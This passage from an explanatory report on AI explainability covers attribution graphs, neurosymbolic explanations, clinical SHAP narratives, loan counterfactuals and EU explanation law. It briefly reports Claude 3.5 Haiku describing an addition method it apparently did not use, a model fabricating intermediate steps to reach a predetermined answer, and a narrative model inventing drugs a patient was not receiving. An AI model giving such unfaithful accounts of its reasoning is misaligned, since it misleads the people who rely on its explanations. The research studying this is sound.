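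Attribution can also catch a network that ignores its input. Marra and colleagues describe a system that sees three digits and learns only from the rule that the first two add up to the third. Reading every image as 0 satisfies the rule, since 0 + 0 = 0. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) treats such trivial solutions as a separate kind of shortcut. A network that always outputs 0 has a gradient of zero everywhere, so its attribution map should be blank.

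A wing's colour and pattern occupy the same pixels, so a network could swap the two concepts and its attribution maps would still highlight the wing. The same is true of the colour and shape of the cube in CLEVR-Hans.

To rule out such exchanges, a developer needs labelled concepts or rules that treat the concepts differently. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules and treats the search for alternative readings as a constraint satisfaction problem, in which a program looks for values that meet a set of conditions. For small tasks like the ones above, a developer can run this search before training. XOR with two digits has a symmetry because swapping 0 and 1 in both digits leaves the output unchanged. A rule for finding the greater of two binary numbers has no such symmetry, since the same swap reverses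 their order.

### Explanations that run from the answer to the pixels

If the concepts are sound, a user may still want one explanation that covers both the rules and the network. Paul, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Explanations for Neuro-Symbolic AI*, build one by working backwards:

1. Find an abductive explanation of the rules' decision, with the concept readings as its features.
2. For each reading in that explanation, find an abductive explanation of the network's output, with the pixels as its features.
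3. Combine the sets of pixels.

In their example, the system has to say whether the handwritten binary number 000 is greater than 101. The first digit of each number is enough to show that it isn't, because a three-digit binary number that starts with 0 is at most 3 and one that starts with 1 is at least 4. The second step therefore has to explain only two of the six digit images. Fixing the pixels it finds guarantees how the system reads both digits, and therefore its answer, whatever the other pixels are.

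Paul and colleagues tested this on number comparisons, patterns in strings of digits, and a Pac-Man-style maze, where the answer is the length of the shortest path past the ghosts. They also tried a narrower guarantee that covers only limited changes to the pixels. Two further versions used SHAP, one on the images that the first step had selected and the other on the whole system as a black box. The table gives the average number of pixels in an explanation and the average time taken to compute it.

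| Task | Pixels in the input | Full guarantee | Narrower guarantee | SHAP on selected images | SHAP on the whole system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare two 3-digit numbers | 4,704 | 1,413 (2 min) | 932 (2 min) | 1,131 (1 s) | 430 (9 min) |
| Match a pattern in 10 digits | 7,840 | 1,422 (3 min) | 742 (2 min) | 1,570 (1 s) | 435 (26 min) |
| Maze with 25 cells | 10,000 | 1,617 (8 min) | 1,033 (10 min) | 1,728 (1 s) | 456 (21 h) |

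For the maze, the first step needed fewer than five of the 25 cells on average. Using the rules to choose the cells cut SHAP's running time from almost 21 hours to about a second, although the result has no guarantee. SHAP on the whole system gave the smallest explanations, but spread them over every digit and cell, including ones that were irrelevant to the answer. The size of these explanations hardly changed with the size of the input, which suggests that the software's settings determined it. Paul and colleagues judged the explanations' quality from examples and did not test them on users.

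The proofs were feasible partly because the networks were tiny. The digit reader had two hidden layers of ten neurons each. The purely neural systems that Paul and colleagues built for comparison were too large for the verifier to explain in a reasonable time.

They also claim that the combined explanation has no redundant pixels if the network processes each image independently. This holds for digits that can only be 0 or 1, but it can fail for concepts with more than two values. Suppose a network classifies a traffic light as red, amber or green, and the rule is to stop at red or amber. A pixel that only distinguishes red from amber is needed to explain "red", so the combined explanation includes it, but "stop" would follow without it. The guarantee still holds, but the explanation is longer than necessary.

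A formal guarantee doesn't show that the names are right either. The networks that read the digits in these tests learned them only through the rules, as in the XOR task. In the number comparisons, swapping 0 and 1 would have turned 000 and 101 into 111 and 010 and made the answer wrong, so training would have discouraged it. Nothing in the XOR task discourages the swap, and if a network made it, a verifier could correctly prove that certain pixels of a handwritten 1 guarantee the reading "0".

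## Language models: stated reasoning, solver proofs and attributions

Users can ask a language model how it reached an answer and get a fluent reply. In March 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic compared one such reply with the model's internal computation. Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's small models, correctly gave 95 as the sum of 36 and 59. When the researchers asked how it got 95, it replied that it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1, and added the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9).

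Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a different method inside the network. One group of internal signals estimated the sum at about 92. Another computed its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together they give 95. The method needs no step corresponding to carrying, because as long as the estimate is off by less than five, the nearest number with the right last digit is the correct sum.

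The reply describes a sound way to add, but apparently not the one the model used. Wick and Thompson designed their reconstructive explanations to differ from the system's reasoning in the same way, but here the difference is a side effect of training. Lindsey and colleagues point out that a model learns to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text and learns to do sums by a separate process, so its explanations need not match its method.

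### How an attribution graph is built

The evidence for the hidden method is an attribution graph, which *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail. The graph combines symbolic and post-hoc explanation. Its nodes have readable names, such as "the sum ends in 5", and its edges are attributions that measure how much one node contributed to another.

Single neurons make poor nodes because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Ameisen and colleagues therefore train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate part of the first. A language model alternates between attention layers, which move information from one word to another, and layers known as MLPs, which process the information at each word. The transcoder learns to reproduce the outputs of the MLPs using a very large number of units, only a few of which are active at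 a time. Ameisen and colleagues call these units features, though they are internal to the network, unlike the input features that SHAP scores. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million of them, with about 235 active for each token (a word or part of a word). Training minimises

Σ ‖ŷₗ − yₗ‖² + a penalty for active features,

where yₗ is the output of the MLP in layer l, ŷₗ is the transcoder's imitation, and the sum runs over the layers.

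The researchers then build a graph for a single prompt:

1. They run the model on the prompt and record its attention patterns and the active features.
2. They replace the MLPs with the features and add an error term wherever the imitation is off, so that the output matches the original model exactly.
3. They hold the attention patterns and a few other quantities at their recorded values. The input to each feature is now a plain weighted sum of earlier activity.
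4. They compute the edge from a feature s to a later feature t as aₛ · wₛₜ, where aₛ is the activity of s and wₛₜ is the derivative of t's input with respect to aₛ.
5. They remove the nodes and edges with little influence on the answer. This typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth and loses about 20% of the behaviour that the graph accounted for.
6. They name the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.

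The fourth step calculates each edge by multiplying the gradient by the input. This is a saliency method from the start of the report, applied here between internal features. The third step makes everything between two features linear, so the edges into a feature add up exactly to its input.

To name the addition features, the researchers ran all 10,000 sums from 0 + 0 to 99 + 99 and plotted when each feature was active. A feature for "6 plus 9" shows up as a regular grid of dots, and one for "the sum is near 92" as a diagonal band. These names are better supported than names guessed from a few example images, because the plots cover every sum in that range.

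The model needs the "6 plus 9" step because a unit that adds up its inputs and compares the total with a threshold can't detect "the sum is 5" directly. Its totals for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 add up to the same amount as its totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If it is active for both of the first two sums, it must also be active for at least one of the other two, neither of which equals 5. An intermediate unit that responds to particular pairs of digits avoids this problem.

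### Changing the features to test the graph

The graph describes the imitation, and the original model could reach the same output in a different way. So the researchers changed features in the original model, one group at a time, setting each group to the negative of its usual activity.

Suppressing the features for "ends in 6" produced 98, as if the last digits had been 9 and 9, but left the size estimate intact. Suppressing the rough-size features disrupted that estimate but not the last-digit path. The exact digits don't always fit this pattern. Suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest, and Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into such details.

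A test on text without a plus sign is more convincing. Lindsey and colleagues found the "6 plus 9" feature active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year. The volume number plus 1959 gives 1995. When they replaced the feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the predicted year became 1998, as one would expect from the features' names.

Part of the agreement between graphs and interventions is automatic. The procedure keeps other features fixed in the layers where it makes the change, so the effects in those layers have to match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give the most weight to effects on the model's output, as in the two examples above.

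These experiments show that the rough estimate and the last-digit lookup both contribute to the answer. They can't show that the model never carries, because a carrying mechanism could be in the part of the computation that the graph misses.

### How much a graph misses

That part can be large. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from that quarter, and even there they say they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The graphs also don't explain why attention moved information from one word to another, because the third step takes the attention patterns as given.

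Measurements of the imitation support the same conclusion. Ameisen and colleagues tested an imitation of a smaller, 18-layer model, without error terms. Its most likely next token matched the original's on half of the test prompts. They also compared the influence that graphs assign to pairs of features with the effect of switching off the earlier feature in the original model. The rank correlation was 0.72, which is high enough for the graphs to suggest hypotheses, but a single edge could easily be wrong.

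Progress since then seems gradual. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) lets the number of active features vary between layers and scores the resulting graphs on 100 prompts. Its replacement score, the share of influence on the answer that traces back to the prompt rather than to an error term, was 0.617, against 0.577 for a version with the same number of active features in every layer. More than a third of the influence still came from error terms, which nobody can interpret. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the graphs to Gemma 3, a model that processes images as well as text, but human experts still derive the final circuit by hand.

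### Evidence of carrying in other models

There is also some evidence that language models do carry when they add. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) trained probes to detect carries inside a model adding three-digit numbers, and the probes were almost 100% accurate by the nineteenth layer. As with any probe, this doesn't show that the model uses the information. A probe might also infer a carry from the sum itself, if the model has already found the sum another way.

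In one intervention in *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), the researchers gave the model 347 + 231, which involves no carry, but replaced the activity of its units-digit circuit with activity from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 produces a carry. If that circuit also handled the carry, the swap should change both the tens and units digits. The researchers concluded that the circuits for different digits work largely independently and that separate mechanisms probably handle carries. This is consistent with the last-digit path in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but it also allows for carries to be handled elsewhere.

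A third approach starts from the model's mistakes. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) treats a digit that is one too low as a sign that the model dropped a carry, and a digit that is one too high as a sign that it added a carry that wasn't needed. Researchers can then look for these carry errors inside the network, although a digit could also be off by one because the model's rough estimate was slightly wrong.

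The graph and the interventions still do not support the calculation that the model described in its reply about 36 and 59. But given these other findings, one model and one sum are too little evidence to conclude that language models in general don't carry when they add.

When a model writes steps before its answer, it can read them as it writes the rest. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) sorted 5,598 fragments of written addition by type. In 405 of them the model recorded a digit or a new carry, and in 195 it added a carry from an earlier column. Later steps can depend on a written "carry over 1". Whether they do is an open question, which someone could test by changing the 1 to a 0 and letting the model continue.

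### When the stated reasons are worth checking

A wrong explanation of an addition does little harm because anyone can check the sum, but in a medical case the user may have only the stated reasons to judge the answer by. Lindsey and colleagues gave the model the case of a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant, with abdominal pain, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes, and asked it for one more symptom to ask about. The model's answer was visual disturbances, and its stated reason was that the case suggested preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy.

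Here the graph supported the explanation. Features for pregnancy and blood pressure activated features for preeclampsia, a word the prompt didn't contain, and these led the model to choose visual disturbances. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model instead chose decreased appetite, a symptom of bile disorders, which had also been active in the graph as an alternative.

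In another case, a man had fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles, and the model suggested asking about chest pain. Its explanation listed acute coronary syndrome first. The graph contained features for that condition, but the symptoms in the prompt activated them only weakly, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the model had compared diagnoses. Both explanations read well, so a doctor who saw only the text would have no reason to trust one more than the other.

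Lindsey and colleagues also describe a case in which the model's written steps looked like a calculation but were misleading. The model already had a target answer and worked backwards from it, making up an intermediate value that would lead there.

### A valid proof of the wrong problem

One way to get reasoning that users can trust is to have another program do it. The language model translates the problem into logical formulas, and a solver derives the answer from them by fixed rules. Delvecchio, Molfetta and Moro (2025), in *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence*, separate methods whose rules constrain the output from methods that reconstruct a plausible line of reasoning afterwards. The solver is of the first kind, and its proof records how the system got from the formulas to the answer, much like MYCIN's rule trace.

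However, the proof starts from the formulas, not the user's words. Suppose a clinic's policy is that patients may take a drug only if they have had a blood test, and Ana has had the test. Does it follow that she may take the drug?

| | Correct translation | Reversed translation |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | may take the drug → has had the test | has had the test → may take the drug |
| Fact | Ana has had the test | Ana has had the test |
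| Solver's result | It does not follow | Ana may take the drug |

The proof in the last column is valid, so checking it line by line would not reveal the error, which occurred earlier, when the model treated "only if" as "if". A solver rejects a formula with a missing bracket, but it cannot detect a reversed arrow, because both versions are well-formed.

The network that swapped 0 and 1 also fed false premises into correct reasoning. Translation errors are easier to catch because a person can read both the sentence and the formula and compare them. But that person has to be able to read logic, and long problems offer many chances for a mistake. If a model had a 95% chance of translating each sentence correctly, and its errors were independent, it would get all the sentences in a ten-sentence problem right only about 60% of the time. At 99% per sentence, it would do so about 90% of the time.

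Checking only the final answers can miss such errors. If a second rule allowed Ana to take the drug for some other reason, both translations would give the right answer. A low error rate on short logic puzzles would also be weak evidence that a model can translate a regulation. Delvecchio and colleagues complain that neurosymbolic research often relies on synthetic datasets and toy tasks designed to suit the method being proposed.

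Regulations are harder to translate into formal constraints because they leave conditions unstated and use terms whose meaning depends on context. Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation*, treat this translation as an unsolved problem, especially where several sets of rules apply at once. They suggest having language models propose formulas and using symbolic methods to check them for consistency, completeness and faithfulness to the regulation's intent. The consistency check is the easiest to automate, but it would miss the mistake about Ana because the reversed rule does not contradict anything.

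A post-hoc test could help check the translation, the one step that the proof doesn't cover. Someone could replace "only if" with "if" in the policy and have the model translate it again. If the formula stayed the same, the model would have ignored a word that determines the meaning. LIME uses the same idea of perturbing the input.

### Three questions from an auditor

Rombach and colleagues at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence study agents, which are language models that carry out tasks in several steps. Their example is quality control in drug manufacturing. When a raw material is contaminated, the company has to classify the problem by severity, contain it, find the cause, and propose corrections. The person who investigates may not be the one who approves the corrections. In the proposed system, a formal model of the process determines the next step, and the language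 model carries it out.

An auditor who reviews a decision afterwards has three questions, and each needs its own kind of explanation.

| Question | Where the answer comes from | How far it can be trusted |
|---|---|---|
| Why did this step happen at this point? | The state and rules of the process model | Faithful by construction |
| What evidence did the agent consider, and how did it reach its judgment? | The language model's stated reasoning, and attributions to the documents | A reconstruction that may not match the computation |
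| Did the step satisfy the formal constraints? | A record of the automatic checks on the output | Reliable for whatever the checks cover |

Rombach and colleagues want audit reports that combine all three and mark which parts the system guarantees and which are only a best effort. Their position paper includes no experiment, but the labels would address a real danger that readers will treat the language model's reasons as being as certain as the process trace printed beside them.

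The answers are also less separate than they appear in the table. In their example, the agent must label a problem as minor, major or critical, and "critical" triggers a mandatory report to the authorities. Suppose the agent wrongly labels a serious contamination as minor. Every check passes, because "minor" is an allowed value and the rule about critical problems doesn't apply. The trace would correctly show that the agent classified the problem at the right point, and the record would correctly show that the output met the constraints. Only the answer about evidence could reveal the mistake, and it is the least reliable of the three.

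Rombach and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their design can prevent skipped approvals and out-of-order steps, but the most useful conditions, such as "the correction addresses the cause", require judgment and are hard to prove formally. For those, they propose passing the case to a person when the model's confidence is low. That would help with the contamination only if the model was unsure of its wrong label.

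### NEURON: turning scores into a clinical narrative

Language models can also rewrite explanations of other models' predictions. Many doctors find a list of SHAP scores hard to use, so in *NEURON*, Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues (2026) use a language model to turn the scores into prose. Their system predicts whether a patient with acute heart failure in intensive care will die in hospital. They trained it on 9,294 stays and tested it on 3,951, all from MIMIC-IV, a public database of hospital records.

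The prediction starts from 18 values, such as age, blood pressure and urine output. NEURON adds two kinds of information from SNOMED CT, a standard vocabulary that arranges clinical terms in a hierarchy. The first is the number of the patient's codes in each broad category. The second is a compressed version of the patient's codes, made up of 32 numbers computed so that terms close together in the hierarchy get similar values.

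The table gives the AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Model | 18 values | With the 32 numbers | With the category counts too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Neural network | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Support vector machine | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Autoencoder | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

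The gains are small but appear in all four models, and Chandrasekaran and colleagues found each one statistically significant. Despite their better AUC, the boosted trees flagged slightly fewer of the patients who died, 18% after the additions compared with 20% before. The 18 values come from the first 24 hours in intensive care, but the hospital assigns the diagnosis codes in MIMIC-IV at discharge. If the SNOMED terms derive from those codes, some of the improvement could reflect information that nobody had when the prediction would have been useful.

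In each model, at least half of the gain came with the 32 numbers, which have no individual meaning. The program combines them into a single item in the explanation. The ontology's terms are symbols, but much of their contribution to the prediction is in a form no one can read.

To write the narrative, NEURON gives a language model the SHAP scores, the patient's values, the relevant SNOMED terms, the clinical notes, and a table of thresholds from the medical literature (for example, that an oxygen saturation of 91% or less is abnormal). Ordinary code writes the sections that list the scores and values, so the language model has fewer opportunities to invent information. The model then combines everything into a summary and is instructed not to mention SHAP or attribution.

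### Whether the narrative goes beyond the scores

Chandrasekaran and colleagues compared the narratives with a plain text version of the SHAP scores. They call the criteria "human-aligned", but a second language model, not people, gave the ratings.

| Criterion | SHAP text | Narrative | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.753 | 0.761 | 0.008 |
| Plausibility | 0.707 | 0.852 | 0.145 |
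| Usefulness | 0.502 | 0.823 | 0.321 |
| Help in making sense of the case | 0.270 | 0.793 | 0.523 |
| Average | 0.558 | 0.807 | 0.249 |

Nearly all of the improvement is in how the text reads. Faithfulness hardly changed, and the faithfulness rating measures only whether the text sticks to the inputs and scores that the language model received, so a SHAP score that misrepresents the predictor wouldn't lower it. The 30 runs behind these averages apparently repeated a single patient's stay, so they show how much the wording varied but not how the system would perform on other patients.

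By another measure, the narratives covered 94% of the total size of the important SHAP scores. That calculation leaves out the 32 numbers, so a narrative could score 100% and still omit an influential part of the prediction.

One of the published narratives goes beyond what its SHAP scores support. It attributes the patient's low oxygen to probable pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs) and treats the kidney results as a sign of cardiorenal syndrome, in which heart and kidney failure worsen each other. It then recommends closer monitoring of kidney function and more help with breathing. All of this may be medically sound, but a SHAP score for oxygen supports only the claim that the low value raised the predicted risk. It doesn't identify the cause of the low value or show that raising the oxygen would make the patient safer.

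The narrative thus mixes an explanation of the prediction with an opinion about the patient. MYCIN's users lacked the medical reasons behind its rules. NEURON supplies such reasons, but the predictor didn't use them. The ban on mentioning SHAP makes it even harder to tell which sentences describe the predictor. Swartout's XPLAIN avoided this problem because it derived the advice and the justification from the same causal model.

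In some runs, a smaller language model also invented details, such as stating that a patient was receiving dobutamine and dopamine, two heart drugs, when the record showed neither. Chandrasekaran and colleagues report that a larger model was more reliable but still invented details despite strict instructions. They recommend using the narratives alongside SHAP, not in its place, and plan a study with clinicians.

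A version of the randomisation check from the start of the report could separate the influence of the SHAP scores from that of the notes and values. It would shuffle the scores, leave the notes and values unchanged, and generate the narrative again. If the narrative stayed much the same, it would be a summary of the patient's chart, even if it read like an explanation of the prediction.

### From heat map to symbols

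Schuler, Scotti and colleagues, in *Bridging Explanations and Logics*, propose a similar role for language models with images. In their example, a network labels a picture as a cat, and a Grad-CAM heat map highlights the ears. A multimodal language model, which accepts images as well as text, looks at the map and writes a logical statement: the highlighted feature is "pointy ears", with probability 0.95. A knowledge base contains the statement that cats have pointy ears, with probability 0.9. One rule connects them:

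a feature explains an animal IF the feature is highlighted AND the animal has that feature.

A logic program treats the two statements as independent and multiplies their probabilities, so pointy ears explain "cat" with probability 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. Whiskers are typical of cats but barely highlighted, so they get 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. Schuler and colleagues call this abductive reasoning, meaning that it finds the most plausible cause of an observation. Unlike the abductive explanations earlier in the report, it guarantees nothing about the classifier's output.

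The proposal addresses the complaint that a heat map leaves the viewer to work out what the network responded to. But it has a language model guess instead, and that model has no more access to the network than the viewer does. As with the grey cube in CLEVR-Hans, the heat map and the resulting statement could be the same if the network had responded to the colour of the fur. The figure of 0.855 combines the translator's confidence about the map with how common pointy ears are among cats, so it is not the probability that the network used the shape of the ears.

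The translator may also be biased towards a sensible answer. Its input image shows the cat, and its training text is full of descriptions of cats, so it might report pointy ears even when the map is blurry or centred on something else. The knowledge base would then confirm the guess, because it contains the same common knowledge. *Bridging Explanations and Logics*, a short proposal with no experiment, names hallucination as a main risk, particularly if language models write the knowledge base as well.

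The method could be more useful when it fails to find an explanation. If the heat map highlighted a sofa and the translator reported it correctly, the program would find no rule connecting sofas to cats. A developer would then know to check whether the network had learned to recognise furniture. The developer could test whether the translator reports what is on the map by pairing the cat picture with a heat map that highlights the sofa and seeing whether the statement still mentions ears.

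## Explaining a refused loan with rules, queries and feature scores

People who are refused a loan usually want to know why, and what would have to change for a new application to succeed. In this invented example, Marta is 61, earns €34,000 a year and has debts of €6,000, and her bank uses the decision tree below.

| Income | Debts | Age | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| €40,000 or more | any | any | approve |
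| under €40,000 | €10,000 or more | any | refuse |
| under €40,000 | under €10,000 | 60 or younger | approve |
| under €40,000 | under €10,000 | over 60 | refuse |

Marta's application follows the last row. Her SHAP scores also depend on the other applicants. Suppose half of them earn at least €40,000, half have debts under €10,000, four in five are 60 or younger, and these three facts are independent. The tree then approves 70% of applicants.

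| Explanation | Result for Marta |
|---|---|
| SHAP scores for approval | Age −0.47, income −0.37, debts +0.13 |
| Rule | An income under €40,000 and an age over 60 lead to a refusal, whatever the debts |
| Smallest change | Age 60 instead of 61 |

The scores show that Marta's age and income counted against her and her low debts counted in her favour. They contain no thresholds, so she can't tell how much more she would have to earn. The positive score for debts might encourage her to pay off the remaining €6,000, which would make no difference. The ranking of the features is at least sensible here, unlike in some of the small models that SHAP's critics have built.

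The rule contains thresholds and shows that Marta's debts are irrelevant. But it guarantees only that the applications it covers are refused. The tree also refuses some applications outside the rule, such as one from a 55-year-old with Marta's income and debts of €12,000.

The smallest change is correct but doesn't help Marta, because she can't become younger. To get a useful answer, she has to be able to specify what she can and can't change.

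### Asking a decision tree questions

State, Ruggieri and Turini (2026), in *REASONX*, describe a program that accepts such conditions. It works on tables of data, and a developer operates it:

1. The developer supplies a decision tree. This can be the model that makes the decisions, or a surrogate for a more complex model.
2. The program turns each path through the tree into a list of linear constraints. A linear constraint compares a weighted sum of features with a number, as in "income < 40,000" or "income − 3 × debts ≥ 0".
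3. The developer enters the applicant's details and the decision, and declares a second, imaginary applicant who gets the opposite decision.
4. The developer adds conditions that link the two, such as "the second applicant is at least as old as the first".
5. A constraint logic program, which combines logical rules with a solver for equations and inequalities, pairs every refusing path for the first applicant with every approving path for the second. It adds the conditions and discards any combination that contradicts itself.
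6. If the developer wants the nearest alternative, the program minimises the distance between the two applicants on each path that remains.

Marta's tree has two refusing paths and two approving ones, which makes four combinations. Her actual figures rule out the refusing path for high debts, leaving two. The queries could then continue like this:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Why did the tree refuse? | Income under €40,000, debts under €10,000, age over 60 |
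| Which applications would it approve? | Income of at least €40,000; or income under €40,000, debts under €10,000 and age 60 or younger |
| Which are nearest to Marta's? | Income €40,000, at a distance of 0.05; or age 60, at a distance of 0.014 |
| What if age can't fall? | Income of at least €40,000 |
| What if income can also rise by no more than €4,000? | No answer |

The distances measure each change as a share of the feature's range, assumed here to be €120,000 for income and 72 years for age. The program gives the best alternative on each approving path, so Marta sees the one she could consider as well as the impossible one. The last reply shows that if her income can't rise above €38,000 and she can't become younger, no change in her debts will help, so she can save herself another application.

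The first answer mentions debts, although they made no difference, because the program reports the whole path the application followed. State and colleagues chose this because a minimal explanation may stop being minimal once the user adds more conditions. They also argue that minimal explanations are generally hard to compute, but ordinary decision trees are an exception. A bank could remove the redundant condition before writing to Marta.

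The developer can also leave a value unspecified. If the query fixes Marta's age and debts but not her income, the program shows that the tree refuses every applicant with that age and those debts who earns under €40,000. An adviser could use that answer for a group of clients. Each answer is a set of constraints, so the developer can add it to the next query.

When the program searches for the nearest alternative, it picks one value for each categorical feature, such as type of employment, and each ranked one, such as level of education. It leaves out other combinations that may be just as near. Its answer is correct, but Marta might have preferred one of the others.

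### How often the program finds an answer

State and colleagues tested the program on four credit datasets and on Adult Income, census records that stood in for loan applications. They limited the trees to three questions per path. The tree was itself the model in one setup and imitated boosted trees in the others, either for all applicants (a global surrogate) or only near the applicant in question (a local surrogate). The table shows how often each surrogate agreed with the boosted trees, and for how many of 100 people the program found an alternative with the opposite result.

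| Dataset | Tree as model: accuracy | Global surrogate: agreement | Global surrogate: people with an alternative | Local surrogate: agreement | Local surrogate: people with an alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 80.2% | 92.1% | 93 | 94.6% | 100 |
| South German Credit | 73.3% | 76.7% | 77 | 95.2% | 65 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 93.6% | 98.3% | 99 | 87.4% | 100 |
| Default of Credit Card Clients | 78.0% | 92.1% | 92 | 99.4% | 96 |
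| Australian Credit Approval | 84.5% | 90.5% | 90 | 99.1% | 80 |

Using the tree itself as the model means it doesn't have to imitate another model, but this can reduce accuracy. On the Adult Income dataset, the boosted trees were 85.1% accurate, about five percentage points higher than the single tree.

High agreement can overstate how good a surrogate is, as with the rules learned from pictures of faces. In the Give Me Some Credit dataset, 93.3% of people belong to one class, so a surrogate that always predicted that class might agree with the boosted trees on most people.

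The local figures for South German Credit need even more caution. To train a local surrogate, State and colleagues generated variants of one applicant, keeping categories and ranked values fixed and changing the other features by up to one standard deviation. Of the dataset's 20 features, 17 are ranked values, so the variants differed in only three features. The surrogate agreed with the boosted trees on 95.2% of these variants, but its explanations can't include the other 17 features. For 35 of the 100 people, the program found no alternative, probably because all or nearly all the variants got the same decision.

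### Speed, and what the comparisons leave out

State and colleagues compared REASONX's search for the nearest alternatives with DiCE, a program that searches for altered inputs that change a model's prediction. Both explained boosted trees trained on Adult Income. With race and sex held fixed, DiCE took 1.0 to 1.7 seconds per person, while REASONX took 0.05 seconds with a three-level surrogate and 0.26 seconds with a five-level one. REASONX's running time grows quickly because each extra level can double the number of paths. It took 2.1 seconds with the five-level surrogate when the distance measure counted only the largest change.

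REASONX also found much nearer alternatives than DiCE, at an average distance of 0.05 to 0.07 against 0.53 to 0.73. But these are distances to the point where the surrogate's decision changes. The boosted trees' decision may change at a different point, and the comparison doesn't include how many of the nearest alternatives changed it.

REASONX took 9 to 16 milliseconds per person to produce a rule, excluding the time to train the surrogate, while Anchors took about 300. The rules from REASONX were also more precise, at 96% to 99% against 89% to 93%. However, Anchors gave a rule for all 100 people, while REASONX gave one for only 70 to 92 of them, depending on the settings. REASONX gives no rule when the surrogate makes the wrong decision or isn't confident enough, so its average precision leaves out the harder cases.

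### When the surrogate is wrong

If the surrogate approves an applicant whom the real model refused, REASONX finds no refusing path that fits and gives no explanation, which is better than giving a false one. The greater danger is a surrogate that also refuses the applicant but switches to approval at a different point from the real model.

Suppose the tree in Marta's case is a surrogate that imitates the bank's real model. For 61-year-olds with her debts, the tree approves incomes from €40,000, but the real model approves them only from €43,000. REASONX estimates how reliable an alternative is by sampling 10,000 points from the range it covers and running the real model on them. For incomes from €40,000 to €120,000, the model would approve about 96% of the points. But if Marta raised her income to exactly €40,000, the bank would refuse her again. The nearest alternative always lies where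 the surrogate's decision changes, so a small error in the threshold is enough to make it fail.

The program guards against this when the answer is a single point by running the real model on that point. Here it would report a reliability of zero. The bank could then ask for an income of at least €43,000 and check again. For wider ranges, the program can estimate reliability only if categories and ranked values are fixed and the other features have limits. The sampling ignores links between features, so it may include combinations that hardly any applicant has.

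The result of a test for discrimination can depend heavily on the surrogate. State and colleagues tested whether a prediction could change when everything about a person stayed fixed except one or two of age, race and sex. They treat a change as initial evidence of discrimination that needs further investigation. In Marta's case, the test would find that the prediction changes if she is 60. The table gives the share of 1,000 people in Adult Income whose prediction could change through age and sex alone.

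| Levels in the tree | Tree as model | Surrogate of the boosted trees |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.3% | 13.2% |
| 4 | 16.5% | 10.3% |
| 5 | 17.5% | 10.1% |

State and colleagues conclude that the boosted trees seem less affected by this kind of bias than the single tree, but with three levels the result is reversed. The boosted trees were the same in all three rows, so the change from 13.2% to 10.1% came from the surrogates. An auditor would have to rerun each suspicious case on the boosted trees before drawing conclusions about them.

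### What European law requires

In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract for €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her credit as insufficient. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) reports in its judgment on the case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), that the company told her it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". An Austrian court found that this explanation did not enable her to understand her score.

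The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. According to a press release from the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU), *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. It may be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, and according to the legal site datenrecht.ch, neither is a detailed description of every step.

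A bank therefore can't satisfy the ruling by sending Marta the formulas of its boosted trees, or a trace through hundreds of them. A list of weights alone is also risky, because the phone customer received a crude version of one. SHAP scores are specific to the person, unlike "equal weighting", but they still don't show how the model used the data. The rule and the nearest possible change come closer to what the court describes, if they are true of the model that made the decision.

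Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers decisions that organisations make on the basis of certain high-risk systems, so it can apply even when an employee makes the final decision. Leaseurope, an association of leasing companies, confirms that systems that judge people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right.

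It is unclear when applicants can start relying on Article 86. The AI Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026. A package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus kept that date and delayed only some duties, according to *Digital Omnibus AI*, a summary by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte. The Slovenian regulator AKOS gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the rules on the group of high-risk systems that includes credit scoring.

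Whether that delay covers Article 86 depends on how one reads the amendments. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* describes the proposed delay as applying to Chapter III of the Act. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading it already applies. But Chapter III defines high-risk systems, and a bank could argue that the right in Article 86 has no effect until that chapter applies. A cautious bank would prepare its explanations now, especially because the GDPR already requires them for fully automated refusals.

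### What a refusal notice needs in the United States

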